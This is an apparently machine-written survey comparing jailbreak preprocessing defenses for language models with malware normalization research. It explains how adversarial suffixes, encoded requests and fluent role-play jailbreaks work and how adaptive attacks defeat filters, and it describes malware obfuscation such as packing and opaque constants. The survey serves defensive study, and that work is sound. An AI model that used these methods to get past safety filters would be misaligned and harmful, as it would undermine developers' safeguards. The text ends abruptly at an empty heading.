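# Input preprocessing defenses against jailbreaks, compared with malware normalization

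## What input preprocessing is and what it could achieve

Input preprocessing is any change or check that a system applies to an input before passing it to the program that will judge or answer it. Antivirus researchers have used it against disguised malicious programs since the early 2000s. By 2014, computer vision researchers were trying it on images altered to fool a classifier. Since 2023, it has also been used against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In each field, researchers hoped to remove whatever makes the attack work, leaving a plain input that the protected program already handles well.

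A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not work on letters or whole words. Software first splits the text into tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. From the tokens so far, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The same text can split in more than one way: Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, give the example of "studying", which can be one token or the pair "study" and "ing". The probabilities also yield a measure of how odd a text is, called perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

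PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Gibberish can have a perplexity in the thousands.

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. This further training covers far fewer kinds of text than the model can process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, and gives two reasons why handwritten jailbreaks succeed. In "mismatched generalization", the prompt is unlike the text covered by refusal training, but the model can still process it. In "competing objectives", the prompt makes the model's training to follow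 instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

### Jailbreaks and disguised malware

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to a request to make the model comply. The best-known search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG; Zou and colleagues, 2023), optimizes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps. Jain and colleagues put this at 513,000 model evaluations. The resulting strings are conspicuous because each sits in one compact place and most have high perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas measured a perplexity above 1,000 for nearly 90% of GCG strings.

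In an encoded request, the attacker writes the harmful wording in a cipher, Morse code, unusual characters or another disguise that the model can still read. NIST lists encoded requests under mismatched generalization, along with translation into less common languages.

A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language and works through its meaning, for example by giving the model a role to play or a pretext for answering. Pratap and colleagues call such a prompt semantic if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and it contains no short run of tokens whose removal would make the jailbreak fail. An attacker can also spread the request over several messages in a conversation so that each looks harmless on its own.

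All of these are still standard tests for defenses. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a new defense, includes suffixes, ciphers and personas among its seven attack families. Some attacks fit more than one category. AutoDAN, for example, uses an automated search as GCG does but produces readable prompts. Pratap and colleagues group it with the suffix attacks, while *TERM* describes it as less dependent on conspicuous suffixes. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, sort jailbreaks by how they work and add that optimization tends to produce gibberish. A preprocessor has only the finished prompt to work with, so this report groups readable prompts from search programs with the fluent jailbreaks.

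Antivirus scanners search files for signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. Malware writers respond with obfuscation, which changes how a program looks but not what it does. They insert instructions that have no effect, or shuffle instructions and add jumps so that they still run in the original order. They also pack programs, compressing or encrypting them and adding a routine that restores them when they run. In *Malware Normalization* (2005), Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues built a tool that undoes these changes before an unmodified commercial scanner examines the file.

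An encoded request is much like a packed program. Both hide their content from the checker in a form that the target model or computer can recover. An adversarial suffix fits the comparison less well because it hides nothing. The harmful request appears beside it in plain words, and the suffix acts on the model directly. A defender therefore has to decode an encoded request, but only has to delete or break a suffix.

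### Filters and normalizers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the common design in a form that fits every case here. The defender puts a preprocessor g in front of an existing classifier f and uses f(g(x)) in place of f(x), where g is built so that g(x) ≈ x. For images, this means the pixel values barely change. For programs it means the behavior stays the same, and for prompts the meaning does, both of which are much harder to measure. In the malware case, f is the scanner. In the prompt case, f is the language model itself or a separate detector that guards it. The design is appealing largely because f stays unchanged, so nobody has to retrain a model or replace a scanner that millions of computers already run.

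The preprocessor g can be a filter or a normalizer. A filter, such as a perplexity threshold, either rejects x or passes it on unchanged. A normalizer rewrites x, ideally turning different versions of the same thing into one standard form, called the normal form. *SoK* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, also separates defenses that only analyze an input from those that alter it. NIST likewise lists perplexity checks under detection, and paraphrasing and retokenization (splitting the text into different tokens than the model normally uses) under input modification.

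Few defenses that rewrite prompts produce a normal form in the strict sense. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing and retokenization, both of which involved chance, so the same prompt could come out differently on each run. Such a defense disrupts an attack without reducing it to a standard form.

Filters and normalizers also fail differently. When a filter wrongly blocks a harmless prompt, the user gets no answer but at least notices. A normalizer can mistakenly change the question, and the user may then get a confident answer to a different one. Jain and colleagues suggest combining the two by using the filter to flag suspicious prompts and rewriting only those.

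### What it takes to close an attack class

An attack class is the set of all attacks that rely on the same kind of change to the input. Suppose a school's chatbot must not give away quiz answers, but pupils can get them by typing the question in random capitals. The attack class is every possible capitalization of the question. The school adds a preprocessing function g that converts all letters to lower case. Whether this stops every attack in the class depends on four conditions.

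The preprocessor g has to map every disguised version of a prompt x to the same form, so that g(t(x)) = g(x) for every disguise t in the class. For example, a question of 30 letters can be capitalized in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion, and lower-casing maps them all to the same string. Lower-casing only the first letter of each word would miss most of them, and an attacker needs only one that gets through.

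The preprocessing function g also has to keep the meaning of harmless inputs. Lower-casing, for example, turns a question about Polish into one about polish. A good model will usually guess the right meaning from context, but a g that removes more detail from the input will lose more of its meaning.

Then g has to read the input as the target reads it. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), by Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, discusses the classic example from network security. Computers may split a message into fragments, and when two fragments overlap and disagree, one receiving system keeps the text of the lower fragment while another keeps the text of the upper. The same fragments could then read "meet at noon" on one computer and "meet at nine" on another, so a monitor that guesses wrong approves a message that nobody received. Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normalizer, a device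 directly in the path of incoming traffic that patches the stream to remove such ambiguities. The paper also lists a drawback, which is that more normalization has a greater effect on the end-to-end meaning of traffic, including harmless traffic.

The position of the preprocessor also matters for prompts. If the language model receives only the rewritten text g(x), there is only one text to interpret. But if a detector checks a decoded copy while the model receives the original, the two may interpret the prompt differently.

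Finally, f has to handle the plain form correctly. If the chatbot gives quiz answers to anyone who asks in lower case, the school has gained nothing. ClamAV, one of the scanners that Christodorescu and colleagues tested, sometimes failed in this way, missing malware after unpacking because it had no signature for the unpacked version. Jain and colleagues saw a similar problem with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. It complied with 95% of harmful requests without any attack, and with 88% when they added an adversarial suffix and then paraphrased the prompt. Paraphrasing could restore the model's normal behavior, which was usually to comply.

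With all four in place, f(g(t(x))) = f(g(x)) for any disguise t in the class, and f already treats g(x) properly. The result covers only disguises in that class. If a pupil replaces letters with digits, for example, that disguise is outside the class, and lower-casing doesn't undo it.

Fluent jailbreaks are hard to fit into this scheme because it is unclear what t would be. According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), handwritten jailbreaks often keep a coherent natural-language form and may show no conspicuous structural anomaly. A g that deleted every role and fictional setting would remove many of them, but it would also ruin the requests of novelists, teachers and game designers. Covering the whole class therefore conflicts with leaving harmless inputs alone.

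### Closed, dearer or displaced

A preprocessing defense can have an effect in three ways, and the attack success rate on old attacks does not show which one occurred.

Input preprocessing may close a class of attacks, meaning that no attack of that kind succeeds any more. This is the hardest result to establish because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, the defender must show that no attack can succeed, and one working bypass is enough to refute that. Some defenses come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Without one, the claim that the class is closed rests on the failure of the attacks tried so far.

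Preprocessing may instead make attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile, since suffix searches already took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and a defense that multiplies the amount again could put attacks beyond a realistic attacker's means. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical, arguing that a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography gets from hard computations. The added computation is also less of an obstacle when suffixes can be reused. NIST notes that some work on many requests and carry over to other models, so an attacker may run the search once and use the result many times. Requiring more computation probably deters casual misuse more than it deters attackers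 who can pay for it.

Attackers may also change method. Jain and colleagues write that a truly adaptive attacker would likely get around a defense against one type of change by selecting another. For prompts, the obvious alternative is plain wording. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources against six models. The mean success rate was 13.33% with no defense and ranged from 10.66% to 16.00% across five preprocessing defenses. Four of the six models refused every prompt even when undefended, so these averages depend almost entirely on the other two. Even so, the results show no sign of general protection.

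Displacement can accompany either of the other results. A defense might block every suffix attack without reducing the number of harmful answers, yet appear fully successful in a test that contained only suffix attacks.

### How researchers test a defense

A static test replays attacks made without the defense in mind, while an adaptive test uses attacks designed against that particular defense. For example, a perplexity filter catches nearly all old GCG suffixes because they are gibberish, so its static result looks excellent. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that also have low perplexity, and only an experiment can show whether that search succeeds. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the 12 had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

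Failure in a static test is still informative about a defense, but success is much weaker evidence that the defense works. Pratap and colleagues, who used non-adaptive prompts, argue that no one can justify a defense that fails against off-the-shelf attacks by pointing to its strength against cleverer ones.

The result also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the responses. Researchers disagree about which to assume. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the practical standard. They reason that companies keep their models' parameters secret, and that anyone who had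 the parameters could retrain the model to stop refusing. This reasoning is fair for the model but less so for the preprocessor, because even a black-box attacker can learn something about a filter by noting which prompts it rejects.

The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the defense and the model then produces harmful content, and they report the share that passes the defense separately. To decide whether content is harmful, some researchers check whether the answer opens with a set phrase, while others use a trained classifier or read the answers themselves. Anwar and colleagues warn that these differences make rates from different papers hard to compare. The rate also needs a baseline. For Alpaca-7B, a rate of 88% doesn't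 by itself show that the defense failed, because the rate was 95% without any attack.

A defense that rejected every prompt would bring the attack success rate to zero, so researchers also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defense flags or blocks. Even at a rate of 1%, a service with ten million harmless prompts a day would reject 100,000 of them. A pure normalizer blocks nothing, so its false positive rate can be zero even if its rewriting makes many answers worse. Its evaluation therefore also needs to compare answer quality on ordinary tasks with and without the rewriting. Wang and colleagues also measure the added delay, which is the average response time with the defense minus the average without it.

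## Malware normalizers, 2001–2006

Christodorescu and colleagues present their malware normalizer as a single-computer counterpart to the network traffic normalizer that Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed in 2001. Traffic is easier to normalize because a normalizer in its path decides what the receiving computer gets. A malware normalizer, which cleans up a file for a scanner, has to work out what the program would do if someone ran it.

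### Network traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a link for signs of attack. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists three reasons an attacker can get past such a monitor. First, the monitor may not handle the network protocol fully. When Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial systems in 1998, none correctly reassembled fragmented messages. Second, the monitor may not know how the receiving computer resolves an ambiguity, as with the overlapping fragments described earlier. Third, it may be unable to tell whether a packet will reach that computer. Each router lowers a packet's time-to-live counter by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so an attacker can send a packet that passes the monitor but expires before it reaches the target.

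Better programming can fix an incomplete monitor, but it can't supply missing facts about distant computers and routes. A monitor could follow every possible reading in parallel, but there would soon be too many to track. In the paper's example, an attacker sends two conflicting packets for each of four letters, and these eight packets allow 16 readings, including "root" and "nice".

The traffic normalizer enforces one reading of the traffic. If two packets conflict, it can replace the later data with the earlier data, so that the monitor and the receiver get the same text. If a packet's time-to-live counter is low, it can raise the counter above the length of the longest route inside the site, so that the packet arrives. Raising the counter breaks traceroute, a tool that maps routes by sending packets with deliberately low counters, and could let a packet caught in a loop through the normalizer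 circulate forever.

The three researchers looked for such cases by going through the packet headers field by field, and identified more than 70 normalizations. They recommend applying a normalization even when they know of no attack it would stop, because it may stop one they missed. This policy works for packets because their headers have a fixed set of fields with published meanings. Programs and prompts have no such list, so defenders mostly have to start from attacks they have already seen.

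Attackers can also target the normalizer itself. They can send fragments of many messages without completing any, which fills the memory where the normalizer holds unfinished messages. A normalizer that runs out of memory can refuse traffic rather than miss attacks as a passive monitor would, but an attacker might exploit this to cut off legitimate connections. Speed was less of a problem, since the prototype processed 100,000 packets a second and the researchers expected a version built into the operating system to keep up with a two-way 100-megabit-per-second link.

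### Undoing reordering, junk code and packing

The malware normalizer rewrites a program only so that the scanner can inspect it. The unpacked program usually wouldn't run, because the normalizer doesn't rebuild the table of system libraries that the program needs.

To restore reordered code, the normalizer uses the program's control-flow graph, a diagram in which each instruction is a point and arrows lead to the instructions that can run next. A recipe can stand in for the program:

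1. Go to step 4.
2. Whisk the eggs.
3. Go to step 6.
4. Crack the eggs.
5. Go to step 2.
6. Fry the eggs.

A cook who follows these steps cracks, whisks and fries. The normalizer enforces one rule: if a jump leads to an instruction, exactly one instruction must also lead into it without a jump. Whisking, in step 2, breaks the rule because step 1 always jumps away, so the cook can reach step 2 only by the jump in step 5. The normalizer deletes that jump and moves the whisking into its place. After it does the same with the other two jumps, the recipe is crack, whisk, fry.

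When several jumps lead to the same instruction, the normalizer has to choose which one to replace. The 2005 version replaces the last one in the file, which is a weak choice because reordering changes which jump comes last. In a 2007 journal version, *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues instead compare the instructions before each jump, though the problem never arose in their tests.

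Junk code is harder to recognize. The normalizer examines every stretch of code with one entry and one exit, and tests whether it leaves all the program's stored values unchanged. The 2007 version uses four checks, each requiring more computation than the last. A pattern matcher recognizes familiar do-nothing sequences. A trial run on random values can prove that a stretch has an effect if any stored value changes. A theorem prover handles code without loops, and a model checker follows loops up to a fixed depth. No method can identify all junk code, so the normalizer removes only what it can prove useless. This should keep it from deleting working code, though it may miss complicated junk.

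Removing junk code doesn't always restore the original program. In an example from the 2007 paper, a malware writer expands the instruction "add 1" to "add 1, subtract 1, add 2, subtract 1". Deleting the first two instructions leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while deleting the last three leaves "add 1". Both results are correct. When it has a choice, the normalizer deletes the largest removable stretch, which here gives "add 1", but in other cases the output may differ from anything the malware writer wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore say that antivirus analysts should run their own sample through the normalizer and take the signature from the output. The normalizer then doesn't have to recover the original, as long as it produces the same normal form every time.

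To unpack a program, the normalizer runs it in an emulator, a simulated computer running Windows 2000, and records everything the program writes to memory. The emulator stops when the program tries to execute code it has written. The normalizer then copies the recorded code into the file and sets the program to start at the point where the emulator stopped. If the result is also packed, the normalizer repeats the process.

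Earlier antivirus emulators ran a suspicious program for a limited time, so a slow program could outlast them. Stopping at the first generated instruction makes the time limit unnecessary, but the method assumes that the program never overwrites its existing code and that it unpacks the same way regardless of its input or environment. Christodorescu and colleagues defend the assumption about input. They argue that malware runs on the victim's computer, where its author isn't there to type anything in, so the file has to contain everything it needs.

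### Detection rates before and after

To test reordering and junk code, Christodorescu and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 90% of a single virus, Beagle.Y. They made 1,000 reordered variants at each level. To test packing, they made 90 variants by running seven common packing tools on several versions of the Netsky and Beagle viruses. The table shows the percentage of variants that each of four antivirus scanners detected before and after normalization. Where a cell has three figures, they are for 10%, 50% and 90% of the program altered.

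| Scanner | Reordered | With junk code | Packed | Packed, then normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton AntiVirus | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| McAfee VirusScan | 36.8 / 50.8 / 49.7 | 65.5 / 44.0 / 17.1 | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 33 / 5 / 0 | 35.0 / 27.0 / 4.4 | 58.9 | 83.3 |
| ClamAV | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 28.9 | 82.2 |

After normalization, all four scanners detected every reordered variant and every variant with junk code. Sophos's detection rate on the reordered variants had previously been between 0% and 33%.

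Norton and ClamAV detected the Beagle.Y variants with reordered or junk code without normalization, because their signatures matched data stored in the file and these changes affect only instructions. This result depended partly on the choice of virus. The 2007 version used ten viruses, with 712 reordered variants and 570 with junk code. Before normalization, Norton detected 67% to 75% of the reordered variants and ClamAV detected 75.5% to 82%. After normalization, both detected 100%. Signatures based on data are also easy to evade, since packing conceals data along with code. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, this is why many viruses combine packing with changes to their code.

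Detection of packed files fell short of 100% even though the unpacking had worked. Some packing tools add repair code that runs before the original program, so the normalized file started in a different place from the original. Some signatures depend on where a program starts. When the researchers corrected the starting point by hand, the scanners identified those viruses reliably. Other misses occurred because ClamAV lacked signatures for the unpacked versions.

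All of these tests were static. The researchers built their own tools to reorder code and insert junk, modeled on those of virus writers, and then undid the same kinds of change. Christodorescu and colleagues' 2005 diagram of malware writers' techniques also includes replacing instructions with equivalent ones and changing which registers (the processor's storage slots) the code uses, but their normalizer handles neither. The two papers report no tests on harmless programs, so the false positive rate is unknown.

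The prototype was also far too slow for an antivirus scanner, which people expect to check a file in the moment before it opens. Reordering and unpacking each took 10 to 15 seconds per program, and removing junk code took about three minutes. Rebuilding a file after its code had been rearranged still required some manual work, because the software that translated machine code into readable instructions made mistakes.

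### Reversing a virus's own rules

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves. The metamorphic engine, which does the rewriting, uses a fixed set of rules, many of which replace a short sequence of instructions with an equivalent one. An analyst with a copy of the virus can extract these rules and might recover the original code by repeatedly applying them in reverse.

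Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006), in *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, show why this can fail. Their small example involves one register, here called A, and the stack, a list on which a program saves values for later. These are two of the rules after reversal, with x standing for any number:

- **Merge:** "set A to x, save A" becomes "save x".
- **Drop:** "save A, set A to x" becomes "save A".

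Both rules are safe only if the program doesn't use the value in A again. Suppose it doesn't, and the normalizer processes the sequence "set A to 4, save A, set A to 9". If it merges first, the result is "save 4, set A to 9", and neither rule applies then. If it drops first, the result is "set A to 4, save A", which then merges into "save 4". The same code can therefore end up in two forms, and a signature taken from one could miss the other.

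Term rewriting, a branch of theoretical computer science, deals with this problem. A set of rules is terminating if no chain of replacements a → b → c → … can go on forever. It is confluent if, whenever x can turn into either y or z, there is some w that both y and z can turn into. If the rules have both properties, every program has exactly one normal form, and the normalizer reaches it regardless of the order in which it applies the rules.

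Reversing the rules guarantees neither property. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Mathur (2006) gives the example of an engine with the rules a → b and b → a. Reversing both produces the same pair, so the normalizer alternates between a and b forever. Pointing each rule toward its shorter side, or toward the alphabetically earlier side if both are equally long, prevents this. Each replacement then makes the program shorter, or alphabetically earlier at the same length, which can't continue forever.

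To make the rules confluent, the normalizer's designer looks for overlaps, where the end of one rule's left side matches the start of another's. The merge and drop rules overlap at "save A". The standard Knuth-Bendix procedure works out the two conflicting results and adds a rule that turns one into the other. The new rule turns "save x, set A to y" into "save x", again provided that the program doesn't use A afterward. The result that was stuck at "save 4, set A to 9" can now also become "save 4". Since a new rule may overlap with existing ones, the procedure has to check again after each addition, and for some sets of rules it never finishes.

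A normalizer also has to treat two programs as equivalent exactly when the engine's rules connect them. If its rules connect more programs than the engine's do, it may mistake other software for the virus, and if they connect fewer, it may miss variants. When all these requirements hold, a match between normal forms proves that the suspicious program is a variant. This is the strict form of the "every disguise" condition, g(t(x)) = g(x), for an attack class consisting of everything a single engine can produce.

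Walenstein and colleagues tested the idea on W32.Evol, a Windows virus that appeared in 2000. They estimated that their copy could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ second-generation variants and 10¹³³⁹ in the third generation, far too many to write a signature for each. They extracted 55 rules by hand and tried the normalizer on 26 variants from six generations. The original had 2,182 lines of code, and the sixth-generation variant had 8,455.

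Without added completion rules, the normalizer reduced that variant to 2,204 lines, of which more than 98% matched the normalized original. Earlier generations matched it even more closely. The researchers then added two rules by hand, which took about two days according to Mathur, and the normalizer reduced all 26 variants to the same 2,166 lines. Processing times ranged from 2.5 seconds for the original to about 11 seconds for the longest variant.

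A normalizer can safely use a rule such as merge or drop only if the program makes no further use of A, and establishing this can require a lot of computation to analyze the whole program. Both prototypes, however, skipped this check and merely gave priority to rules that are safe everywhere. The single normal form therefore lacks some working instructions and, as Mathur acknowledges, isn't equivalent to the virus. This doesn't matter for scanning, because a scanner only compares the normalized copy and never runs it, but a harmless program might still reduce to the same form. Walenstein and colleagues found only three places where the completed rules had gone wrong, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would have a harmless program that differed from W32.Evol in just three lines. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on harmless programs.

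### Normalizers that need no copy of the engine

A more general approach is to simplify every program the same way, whatever virus it may contain. Lakhotia and Mohammed (2004), in *Imposing Order on Program Statements to Assist Anti-Virus Scanners*, tried this for viruses that reorder statements and rename variables. Two statements can swap only if neither depends on the other. For example, "A = 0" and "B = 3" can swap, but "G = A + B" has to come after both.

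Their method collects statements that can change places and sorts them by a description that ignores variable names. If two statements have the same description, it tries up to five more descriptions, such as one based on the statements that supply their values. Statements that are still tied stay in random order. Finally, it renames the variables. For example, "A = 0, B = 3, G = A + B" and "P = 3, Q = 0, G = P + Q" both become "V1 = 0, V2 = 3, V3 = V1 + V2".

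Lakhotia and Mohammed summarize the result as a reduction from 10¹⁸³ possible variants to 10²⁰. They measured this on five collections of non-malicious C programs and counted only variants made by reordering statements. On average, the share of statements that could be reordered fell from 55% to 6%. The 10¹⁸³ and 10²⁰ figures seem to be the largest counts before and after, which belong to different programs. The count fell from about 10¹⁸⁴ to 1.3 million for a neural network simulator, and from 10¹¹³ to 203 for a collection of computer vision programs. For Cook, a build tool, it fell only from 10⁴⁷ to about 10²¹.

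An antivirus company could conceivably store 203 signatures for one virus, but not 10²¹. The researchers call their test a best case because virus code is deliberately hard to analyze. They also had not yet adapted the method from source code to machine code, the form in which viruses usually spread.

*Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware*, by Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga, describes a tool that simplifies machine code with techniques borrowed from compilers. Compilers remove unnecessary computation, and a virus that has rewritten itself several times contains a lot of it. The tool carries known values forward, deletes results that the program never uses, simplifies arithmetic and removes branches that can never run, repeating these steps until nothing more changes. The researchers argue that this should work because a virus that rewrites itself must be able to analyze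 its own code before each rewrite, which keeps its disguises fairly simple.

They did not expect a single normal form, since some leftover instructions always resist removal. They therefore described each piece of code by seven counts, including its calls and various kinds of jump, and measured the distance between two pieces a and b as

d(a, b) = √( Σ (mᵢ,ₐ − mᵢ,ᵦ)² ), summed over the seven counts mᵢ.

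The test used 114 samples of the decryption routine from MetaPHOR, a virus that keeps its main code encrypted. Before normalization, 29 samples were at a distance below 1 from the original. Afterwards, 85 were, and another 19 were at a distance between 1 and 2. The counts are whole numbers, so a distance below 1 means all seven are identical.

Bruschi and colleagues also compared the original with about 1,000 functions, or small units of code, from ordinary system programs. Four were at a distance between 1 and 2, and none was closer. A scanner that required identical counts would therefore have caught 75% of the MetaPHOR samples with no false alarms. Allowing distances up to 2 would have raised this to 91%, but would also have flagged about 0.4% of harmless functions. At that rate, a large program with thousands of functions would probably trigger several false alarms. Large programs would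 also have been slow to scan, because normalizing a single function took between 0.2 and 8 seconds.

Walenstein and colleagues object that general methods like these can't guarantee that variants of a virus end up in the same form, and that a malware writer who knows the simplifications can easily choose changes that survive them. Their own method gives this guarantee when completion succeeds, but only for an engine that someone has reverse-engineered. They consider this acceptable because metamorphic engines are difficult to write, change slowly and often reappear in other viruses.

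The general methods, too, can reverse only the changes their designers thought to include. All these normalizers also send their output to a program that looks for known malware, so even a perfect normal form of a new virus would match nothing until an analyst had found a sample and added it to the database. Walenstein and colleagues reply that signature scanning has always had this limitation and has still been useful, as long as antivirus companies update their databases often.

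## Where malware normalization fell short, 2007 onward

Walenstein and colleagues gave all 26 of their W32.Evol variants the same normal form by adding rules by hand. They warned that completion fails for some sets of rules and that malware writers might exploit this. In 2008, the same group proved the more general result that building a normalizer from an engine's complete set of rules is undecidable, which means no procedure can do it for every engine.

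### Undecidable and hard problems

With a perfect normalizer, an analyst could determine whether an engine's rules connect any two programs by normalizing both and comparing the results. But mathematicians have known since 1947 of finite sets of replacement rules for which no procedure can always determine this. An engine with such rules has no perfect normalizer.

Less exotic engines can also be hard to normalize. If completion runs forever or adds too many rules, an analyst could stop it early and store a signature for each remaining normal form, but there may be too many forms. Obfuscation can also make it impossible to check where rules such as merge and drop are safe. Virus writers have a reason to avoid rules that are both terminating and confluent, because an engine's copies would then eventually settle into one form, and a scanner could recognize them by applying the same rules.

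Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, object that undecidability proofs about malware allow programs unlimited time and memory. They consider whether a program will unpack itself, meaning that it runs code outside its original instructions or overwrites those instructions. With limited memory this is decidable, since a computer with finitely many states must eventually stop or repeat one. With limited time it is NP-complete, so an input that makes the program unpack can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They concede that this can still be too hard in practice, but note that engineers who verify computer chips have worked on such problems for three decades. Theory therefore rules out a guarantee for every possible program, but a normalizer could still work on most real malware.

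The 2005 normalizer used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to undo reordering. This required determining where each jump leads. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* how an attacker could deliberately obstruct static analysis. They replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the destination of a jump, with calculations that always produce the same number but are hard to analyze.

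One version uses 3-satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a certain kind of formula. Real instances have three variables in each clause, but two are enough to show the idea:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

At least one clause fails whatever the values of a and b. Checking this takes four trials, but each added variable doubles the number, and 100 variables would require more than 10³⁰. The disguised program contains a formula that no values can satisfy. When it runs, it tries random values in the formula and produces 0 because some clause always fails. An analyzer would have to prove that the formula has no solution to be certain of the 0 without running the program.

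The argument concerns the worst case, so particular formulas may be much easier to solve. Targeted heuristics later defeated a more rigorous version of the construction with high probability. An analyzer could also run the calculation a few times and guess that the answer is always 0. Moser and colleagues describe a variant that resists such guessing, but acknowledge that running the whole program from the start defeats it.

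"Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection" (2007) tested its obfuscation methods on three worms that four commercial scanners all recognized. After obfuscation, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three. McAfee and AntiVir still caught two each, because their signatures relied at least partly on data in the file. A more advanced research detector, which looked for code that copies its own file, had found all three worms but now found none. It failed partly because its disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, could no longer follow the jumps. The 2005 normalizer also depended on a disassembler, so it would probably have failed too.

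The disguise made programs 237% larger on average, or up to 30 times larger with big formulas, and about 50% slower. This would do little to deter an attacker, since the malware runs on someone else's computer. Nobody had seen these techniques in real malware in 2007, but Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders would have to run suspicious code as well as read it. *LOOP*, which describes a tool for finding fake branches, likewise reports that analyzing a recorded run avoids most tricks that stop static analysis, including these disguised numbers.

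### Layered and custom packers

The 2005 normalizer already ran programs in an emulator to unpack them, and packing was malware writers' most common disguise. A 2010 analysis found packing in more than 95% of 100,000 malware samples, although *WaveAtlas* (2015) points out that 56% of them belonged to one family.

Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015), in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection*, studied how packers worked. One collection had 685 samples made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. The other had 6,088 malware samples from 2007 to 2014 that unpacked themselves but that standard tools for identifying packers did not recognize. The researchers sorted both into six types:

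| Type | How the program unpacks | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores the whole program | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several layers unpack one after another | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Layers jump back to earlier layers | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Packer code keeps running alongside the restored program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | The packer restores pieces of the program as they are needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
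| VI | As in V, but the packer hides each piece again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Many unpacking tools assumed that the last layer contained the original program. That assumption was wrong for 14% of the custom samples and almost 10% of the off-the-shelf ones. A sample packed with ACProtect had up to 216 layers, with the original program in the second. Type VI packers never keep the whole program in memory at once, so no single snapshot can capture it. No general unpacker at the time handled types V and VI, but they made up only 1% of the custom samples.

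Each layer also takes time to unpack, which helps malware outlast an emulator with a time limit. Some samples protected by the packer Armadillo had about 100 layers. At the 2005 prototype's speed of 10 to 15 seconds per round, 100 rounds of unpacking would take 17 to 25 minutes. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues could let each sample run for up to half an hour in a laboratory, but that is too long when someone is waiting to open a file.

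Even running a program for unlimited time doesn't reveal code that it never unpacks. Some malware restores a function only when the attacker's server sends the matching command. The file contains all the code, as the designers of the 2005 normalizer assumed, but part of it stays packed until the command arrives. Other malware tries to detect or obstruct the emulator. *Custom packer defeats multiple automation systems* (Zhang, 2015) describes a packer sold on the underground market that combines defenses against automated analysis, virtual machines and reverse engineering.

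### Few engines but many packers

Walenstein and colleagues argued that metamorphic engines could be modeled one at a time because there are few of them and they change slowly. Sharma and Sahay (2014), in *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares*, agree that few malware programs are truly metamorphic, and name four virus-making kits that were falsely claimed to be. The argument is good for these few engines, since it doesn't matter that some imaginable engine has no normalizer if the real ones do.

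Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite estimates that 35% of packed malware used a packing routine written by the malware's own author, and that new packing engines appeared every day. An attacker can also keep a metamorphic engine on the server that distributes the malware and send each victim a different copy. The copies don't contain the engine, so an analyst can't extract its rules. The slow change in metamorphic engines before 2006 is also weak evidence of what their writers would have done if scanners had started to normalize the code.

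The packer study does support a weaker version of the argument. It found no trend toward more complex packers between 2007 and 2014, and types I to III accounted for about 85% of both collections. A defender who can't keep up with every new packer can still build a tool for the common types. But the researchers suggest that packers may not have grown more complex because the average one was already complex enough to get past automated scanners.

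### When the scanner and the program read a file differently

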